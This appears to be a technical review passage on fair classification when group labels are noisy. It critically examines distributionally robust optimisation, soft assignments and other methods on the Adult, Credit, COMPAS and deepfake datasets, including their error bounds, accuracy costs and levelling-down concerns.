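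On Bank, with 20% of labels flipped, adding DRO raised the violation from 0.087 to 0.105, possibly in part because γ was too small. Wu and colleagues list the same values, 0.1 to 0.5, for γ and for the share of labels flipped. If they set γ equal to the share flipped, the bound did not account for the compounding over pairs or the change in group sizes. People under 25 or over 60 make up only about 5% of Bank, so flipping even 10% of labels at random would mean that about 69% of the people recorded in that group don't belong to it.

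They also flipped 60% to 90% of the labels in Default and reported similar violations. Flipping 90% of the labels between two groups is the same as swapping the groups' names and flipping 10%, so these settings are less extreme than they sound.

### Estimating the bound for deepfake images

In the deepfake tests the true error rate was unknown, so Wu and colleagues estimated it with CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. For example, they compared each image labelled "woman" with two descriptions, one of a photo of a woman and one of a photo without a woman. If the image matched the second at least as well as the first, they counted the label as wrong. The share of pairs with at least one wrong label gave them a γ of 0.02, which corresponds to about 1% of individual labels.

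The 1% figure from CLIP is an estimate, but the guarantee needs an upper limit. Software had inferred the original labels from the images, and CLIP may make the same mistakes. If 5% of the labels were wrong and CLIP detected only a fifth of those errors, the estimate would still be 1%. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP isn't perfectly reliable, so they don't use it to relabel the images.

Wu and colleagues tested the estimate by training detectors with γ set to 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. The violation was lowest at 0.02, and they take this as confirmation. The test is similar to one the NeurIPS reviewer had proposed, but it can't show that 0.02 is correct. In theory, the guarantee holds for every γ at or above the true distance, so the violation need not be lowest when γ equals that distance. They also measured the violation using inferred group labels, so the test can't show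 how fair the detectors were to the true groups.

The same weakness affects the main deepfake results. Wu and colleagues trained two kinds of detector on one collection of images and tested each on four. Adding DRO lowered the violation in all eight comparisons, for example from 0.010 to 0.006 and from 0.099 to 0.073, but these violations were again measured using inferred labels. They repeated only one of the eight comparisons on a test set whose labels people had corrected. There, the violation was 0.007 for the DRO version, 0.011 for the best rival and 0.029 for a detector trained without regard to fairness.

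Wu and colleagues say their work is limited by having no equivalent estimate for tabular data, so a lender whose records contain no images still has to check its group labels against people's true groups.

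## What the guarantee costs and whether it held in tests

In the main published tests, DRO usually kept the true groups within the tolerance, but it often made the classifier much less accurate. With 20% of the group labels in one dataset wrong, its error rate was 20.0%, compared with 14.5% for a classifier with no fairness constraint and 24% for one that answers no to everyone.

With only 10% of labels wrong, DRO returned a classifier that the exact robust constraint would have ruled out. Its error rate was 15.2%, an apparently small loss of accuracy. The tests are therefore evidence about the training algorithm, but they don't show how much accuracy meeting the guarantee would sacrifice.

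### Error rates on Adult and Credit

Wang and colleagues tested DRO and soft assignments on two public datasets. One of them, Adult, covers 48,842 people from the 1994 US census, and the classifier predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year. The groups are white people, Black people and everyone else. Under the fairness constraint, no group's true positive rate, the share of its high earners whom the classifier identifies, may be more than 5 percentage points below the overall rate.

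The Credit dataset covers 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, grouped into three levels of education, and the classifier predicts who will default. Wang and colleagues imposed equalized odds with a tolerance of 3 points by setting a lower limit on each group's true positive rate and an upper limit on its false positive rate.

Wang and colleagues' original manuscript had an experiment on police searches instead of Credit, and reviewers objected to it. One pointed out that the classifier was trained on whom the police had searched before, so equal opportunity meant an equal chance of being searched. The "true" race labels also seemed to be officers' descriptions. The same reviewer noted that a classifier can satisfy equal opportunity by predicting yes more often. The Credit experiment prevents this by limiting false positive rates.

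Wang and colleagues created wrong labels by picking between 10% and 50% of people at random and moving each to one of the other two groups, also at random. They trained linear classifiers with the recorded group as a feature, and repeated the test on ten random splits of the data.

The table gives average results on test data, with standard errors for the violations. Each violation is for the group that did worst on average. It is that group's shortfall (or, for false positive rates, its excess) minus the tolerance, in percentage points. The constraint holds if the violation is zero or less.

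| Dataset | Labels wrong | DRO: error | DRO: violation | Soft assignments: error | Soft assignments: violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10% | 15.2% | 0.2 ± 1.9 | 14.8% | −4.8 ± 0.2 |
| Adult | 20% | 20.0% | −4.5 ± 0.3 | 15.7% | −4.8 ± 0.2 |
| Adult | 30% | 21.6% | −4.4 ± 0.4 | 15.8% | 0.2 ± 3.0 |
| Adult | 40% | 20.9% | −1.9 ± 3.1 | 18.8% | −1.6 ± 1.6 |
| Adult | 50% | 21.9% | −3.0 ± 3.2 | 21.8% | 0.4 ± 0.6 |
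| Credit | 10% | 20.6% | −0.6 ± 0.6 | 18.2% | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| Credit | 20% | 20.9% | −0.8 ± 0.8 | 18.2% | 0.4 ± 0.5 |
| Credit | 30% | 21.2% | −0.6 ± 0.6 | 19.8% | −2.5 ± 0.7 |
| Credit | 40% | 21.0% | −1.7 ± 0.8 | 21.3% | −2.8 ± 0.5 |
| Credit | 50% | 21.1% | −1.5 ± 0.6 | 21.1% | −1.4 ± 0.4 |

When Wang and colleagues enforced the fairness constraints on the true groups, the error rate barely changed. It was 14.6% on Adult and 18.0% on Credit, compared with 14.5% and 18.0% for classifiers with no constraint. Nearly all the extra errors in the table therefore come from not knowing which group labels are right.

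These error rates are worse than they look because positive cases are rare in both datasets. About 23.9% of the people in Adult are high earners and 22.1% of those in Credit defaulted, so a classifier that predicts "no" for everyone is wrong only that often. An unconstrained classifier improves on that baseline by only about 9 points on Adult and 4 on Credit. With 10% of group labels wrong, DRO kept 92% of that improvement on Adult but just over a third on Credit. With 20% wrong, it kept 42% on Adult, while soft assignments kept 87%. With half the labels wrong, neither method kept more than a quarter on either dataset.

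The unfairness in Adult was small by comparison. The unconstrained classifier exceeded the fairness tolerance by 2.3 points. Each of the two smaller groups has only a little over 100 high earners in a test set, so the excess amounts to two or three people. With half the group labels wrong, DRO made over 700 more mistakes than the unconstrained classifier on a test set of about 9,800 people.

### How reliably the constraints held

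Wang and colleagues report that both robust methods satisfied the constraints on average at every noise level. Four of the twenty averages in the table are slightly above zero, but by less than one standard error.

The violation varied widely between splits. A standard error of 1.9 points over ten splits implies a standard deviation of about 6 points. DRO's average violation on Adult with 10% of labels wrong was 0.2 points, so the constraint probably failed in about half of those splits.

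Some of this variation is sampling error in the test sets. If a group has about 100 high earners and the classifier identifies 60% of them, the standard error of that rate is about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the tolerance. The unconstrained classifier's violations also varied by about that much.

The lowest possible violation on Adult is about −5 points, because some group is always at or below the overall rate, so a value near that doesn't show that the groups were nearly equal. Where the standard error is only 0.2 points, the worst-off group was presumably white people, who make up about 91% of high earners and so have almost the same rate as the population overall. The constraint doesn't limit how far the other groups can be above the overall rate. For example, if white people were half a point below it, everyone else combined would be about 5 points above it.

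### Why the results look better than the theory allows

DRO's result on Adult with 10% of labels wrong is too good. A robust constraint on true positive rates needs a tolerance of at least the average error bound divided by the base rate. With a bound of 0.10 and a base rate of 23.9%, that is 42 percentage points, and Wang and colleagues allowed 5. A tolerance of 5 points would require an error bound of at most

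0.05 × 0.239 ≈ 0.012.

Above that threshold, the exact constraint permits only classifiers that identify either at most 5% of high earners or all of them. The first kind misclassifies at least 22.7% of people, and the second, in practice, has to label nearly everyone a high earner.

DRO misclassified only 15.2% of people. Even if every error had been a missed high earner, it would still have identified 36% of high earners. The adversary could easily make such a classifier fail. If a classifier identifies 60% of the high earners in a recorded group where 24% of people are high earners, the adversary can lower the share identified by 42 points, to 18%.

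On Credit, the largest workable bound is even smaller, at 0.03 × 0.221, or about 0.007. Unless a classifier is perfect or flags nearly everyone, the two constraints with a bound of 0.10 let it identify at most 3% of defaulters, and only if it never flags anyone else. Its error rate is then at least about 21.4%. DRO's error rates were only slightly lower, at 20.6% to 21.2%. On Adult, DRO also came close to the predicted collapse once 30% or more of the labels were wrong.

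The soft-assignment results conflict with the exact constraint as well. In the Adult dataset, about 5% of people belong to the smallest group. After 10% of all labels are changed at random, 52% of the people recorded in that group actually belong to other groups. Fewer than a quarter of the people recorded in the group are high earners, so every high earner the classifier identifies there could belong to another group, and the group's true rate could be zero. No useful classifier can satisfy the exact constraint under these conditions, yet the soft-assignment classifier had an error rate of 14.8%.

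The most likely explanation is the slack that Wang and colleagues added during training. They replaced each yes-or-no decision with a hinge function of the classifier's score s. This function is never below the quantity it replaces. The usual substitutes are max(0, 1 + s) for a yes and max(0, 1 − s) for a no. For each person, the original yes and no values add up to 1, but the substitutes add up to at least 2.

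A group's shortfall is the overall rate of yes answers plus the group's rate of no answers, minus 1. The average real shortfall across groups, weighted by each group's number of high earners, is zero. If both rates use the substitutes, as the paper's description suggests, this average is at least 1, or 100 percentage points. Every classifier would then violate the training constraint, even with correct labels. Wang and colleagues added enough slack to satisfy the constraint on the training data, which on Adult would mean at least 95 points on top of the 5-point tolerance. No real shortfall can exceed 100 points, so a constraint that loose would guarantee nothing about the actual decisions.

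The adversary may also have been too weak. In the DRO algorithm, it does nothing while a group's penalty is zero, and the penalty can stay at zero if the classifier satisfies the constraint on the recorded group. The classifier might then never be trained against the worst case. For soft assignments, the tuned settings include a step size for the weights, so Wang and colleagues may have updated the weights gradually instead of solving for the exact worst case.

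They also report that, on average, the classifiers satisfied the robust constraints on test data. The calculation above shows that this can't be true of the exact constraints, so they presumably measured an approximate worst case.

### An error bound that was too small

The error bound in these tests was also too small for the smallest groups. Wang and colleagues set it to the miss rate, but randomly changing labels enlarges a small group, and Lemma 1 then doesn't apply. In Adult, changing 10% of the labels almost doubles the smallest group, from 4.9% to 9.2% of the data. The smallest group in Credit, people with a high school education or another qualification, is larger, at about 18% of clients.

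| Labels wrong | Bound from the miss rate | Safe bound, smallest group in Adult | Safe bound, smallest group in Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| 30% | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 40% | 0.40 | 0.87 | 0.60 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.70 |

Although a safe bound can be larger than the actual distance, the actual distance in Adult exceeds 0.10 when 10% of the labels are wrong. The recorded label was one of the features. Everyone in the recorded group has that label but only 90% of the true group does, so the distance is at least 0.10 even if the two groups are otherwise identical. It is larger if any kind of person is at least 1.24 times as common in the true group as outside it. This is certainly the case for some kinds of people, because nearly two thirds of the true group are Asian or Pacific Islander and country of birth is another feature.

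The paper's pseudocode instead sets the bound from the false-inclusion rate, which would be safe for these small groups, but its description of the experiments uses the miss rate. The larger bounds from the false-inclusion rate would make the exact constraint even harder to satisfy.

The undersized bound probably did little harm here because the errors were random. This randomness also limits what the tests can show, because a lender that could rely on errors being random would do better to scale its tolerance than to use DRO. A reviewer asked for an experiment with a real proxy, such as postcode, instead of simulated errors, but the published tests don't include one.

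### Tests with deliberately chosen errors

Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi tested DRO under harsher conditions. They used COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 criminal defendants, with men and women as the groups. The classifier outputs yes when it predicts that the defendant won't reoffend.

The adversary first finds the most accurate classifier whose fairness ratio is at least 0.9. It then takes members of one group with that classifier's most confident "no" predictions and changes their group label to the other group. One version relabels only people who reoffended, and the other only people who didn't. Each version changed 1.75% of the group labels. The table compares the groups' false positive rates, so a ratio of 1 means that reoffenders in both groups were equally likely to get a "yes".

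| Method | Reoffenders mislabelled: ratio | Reoffenders mislabelled: accuracy | Others mislabelled: ratio | Others mislabelled: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.75 | 65% | 0.75 | 67% |
| DRO | At most 0.82 | About 64% | 0.84 | 65% |
| Soft assignments | 0.87 | 64% | 0.76 | 64% |
| Denoised constraints | 0.97 | 55% | 0.84 | 55% |
| Error-tolerant program | 0.92 | 60% | 0.87 | 64% |
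| Post-processing for equalized odds | At most 0.82 | About 64% | 0.92 | 59% |

DRO improved fairness and lowered accuracy by only one or two points, so the heavy losses on Adult and Credit are not inevitable. Soft assignments worked well when the adversary mislabelled reoffenders but barely helped when it mislabelled others. The classifier trained with denoised constraints reached a ratio of 0.97 only by predicting "yes" for everyone.

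Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi gave the DRO software both the true and the recorded labels so that it could calculate its error bounds. No lender could do this, so the comparison favours DRO in that respect. It also puts DRO at a disadvantage, because the software limits the difference between rates while the table shows their ratio.

They also ran tests on approval rates without DRO, in which the adversary changed 3.5% of the labels. When it mislabelled reoffenders, the error-tolerant program raised the ratio from 0.80 to 0.92, while accuracy fell from 67% to 60%. Post-processing reached a ratio of 0.87 with 65% accuracy. When the adversary mislabelled other people, post-processing had a worse ratio and lower accuracy than the error-tolerant program.

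In tests by Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi with random errors in up to 3.5% of each group's labels, post-processing balanced fairness and accuracy better than every other method they tried, even though it makes no allowance for wrong labels. They suggest that it benefits from making no pessimistic assumptions and from having more kinds of classifier to choose from.

Methods designed for random errors can fail badly when the errors aren't random. In a simulation with two equal groups, an unconstrained classifier was almost perfectly accurate and already met the required ratio of 0.8. With 5% of the labels wrong, the denoised constraints lowered accuracy to 80%, while the error-tolerant program stayed above 99%.

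Guarding against the worst case can worsen results even when the worst case doesn't occur. On Adult, Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi let an adversary change between 0.5% and 1.5% of the labels. As that share rose, the best ratio that the error-tolerant program could reach fell more than it did for the rival methods. They attribute this to the program guarding against a worse adversary than the one in the test. High-earning women make up less than 4% of the people in Adult, so an adversary that could change 4% of the labels could relabel all of them as men.

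### Comparisons with simpler methods

The denoised constraints can also remove all of a classifier's useful accuracy when errors are random. In one test on Adult, 30% of women and 10% of men had the wrong group label. An unconstrained classifier was 80% accurate, and the ratio between the groups' approval rates was 0.31. With a required ratio of 0.9, the denoised constraints reached 0.85, but accuracy fell to 76%, the same as answering no to everyone. Enforcing the constraint on the recorded labels gave the same accuracy and a ratio of 0.68. Soft assignments, which constrained false positive rates instead, were only 70% accurate. The test measured the ratios on the recorded groups, so they don't show how fair any method was to the true groups.

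A broader comparison is more favourable to methods that allow for noise. In *When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes*, Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson (2023) used four real datasets and artificial errors to compare methods that rely on group labels, methods that tolerate wrong labels and methods that use no group labels. They conclude that the last two kinds can "potentially" perform about as well as the first, even when the labels are noisy.

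That conclusion shows only what is possible, so a lender can't assume it will hold on its own data. It also weakens the case for estimating an error bound, because a lender may get similar results without using group labels at all, though it would still need some true labels to find out. The more recent tests by Wu and colleagues concern rankings, so they don't settle the matter for approval decisions.

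### What a met constraint leaves open

A classifier that meets the constraint on one dataset may fail it on another. Ehyaei and colleagues found that the measured gap varied widely between samples even with the classifier fixed. To estimate a true positive rate of 60% to within 5 points, with 95% confidence, a lender would need about 370 high earners from the group. Only about 12% of the Black people in the Adult dataset are high earners, so the lender would need a sample of roughly 3,100 Black people, all with correct labels.

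The constraint also protects only the groups the lender names. Wang and colleagues warn that people at the intersection of two groups can still be harmed. Suppose each of the four combinations of race and sex in the table has the same number of applicants.

| Approval rate | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White applicants | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| Black applicants | 40% | 80% | 60% |
| All applicants | 60% | 60% | 60% |

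A lender can satisfy demographic parity exactly for race and for sex while approving white women and Black men at half the rate of everyone else. The lender could treat the four combinations of race and sex as separate groups, but the robust constraint would be much harder to satisfy. If race and sex labels are each wrong for 10% of people, independently, 19% of people are assigned to the wrong combination. At the base rate in the Adult dataset, this raises the smallest tolerance DRO can certify for true positive rates from 42 to 79 percentage points.

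A more basic objection is that a classifier can make groups equal by making everyone worse off. Suppose it identifies 70% of qualified applicants in one group and 60% in another, and a fairness constraint closes the gap by lowering both rates to 55%. Philosophers call this the levelling-down objection to equality. It applies especially to DRO, because one of the few ways to satisfy the exact constraint on the Adult dataset is to identify at most 5% of high earners.

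Levelling down is less of a danger when the lender has a fixed number of loans to make, because a loan refused to one applicant goes to another. The danger also depends on what a positive prediction means. In Credit it means that the client will default, so a classifier that never predicts a default never wrongly flags a client, and the lender bears the cost of the defaults it misses.

One reply to the objection is to set a minimum level of performance, such as requiring the classifier to identify at least 40% of the qualified applicants in every true group. Under DRO, the rate in each recorded group would then have to be at least 40% plus the error bound divided by the group's base rate. With a bound of 0.10 and a base rate of 24%, that is 82%. The lender can reach this rate by approving more people in every group, but more borrowers would then default. A limit on the gap between groups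 works differently, because a lender cannot raise every group above the average.

Adding a floor doesn't make an impossible fairness constraint possible. With a tolerance of 5 points, the only classifiers that meet the constraint on Adult would be those that identify every high earner, which in practice means classifying almost everyone as a high earner. If the lender also caps the error rate, no realistic classifier qualifies. A lender that checks the exact constraint will discover this before it uses the classifier. It can then widen the tolerance, get better labels, or keep the floor and drop the limit on the gap.
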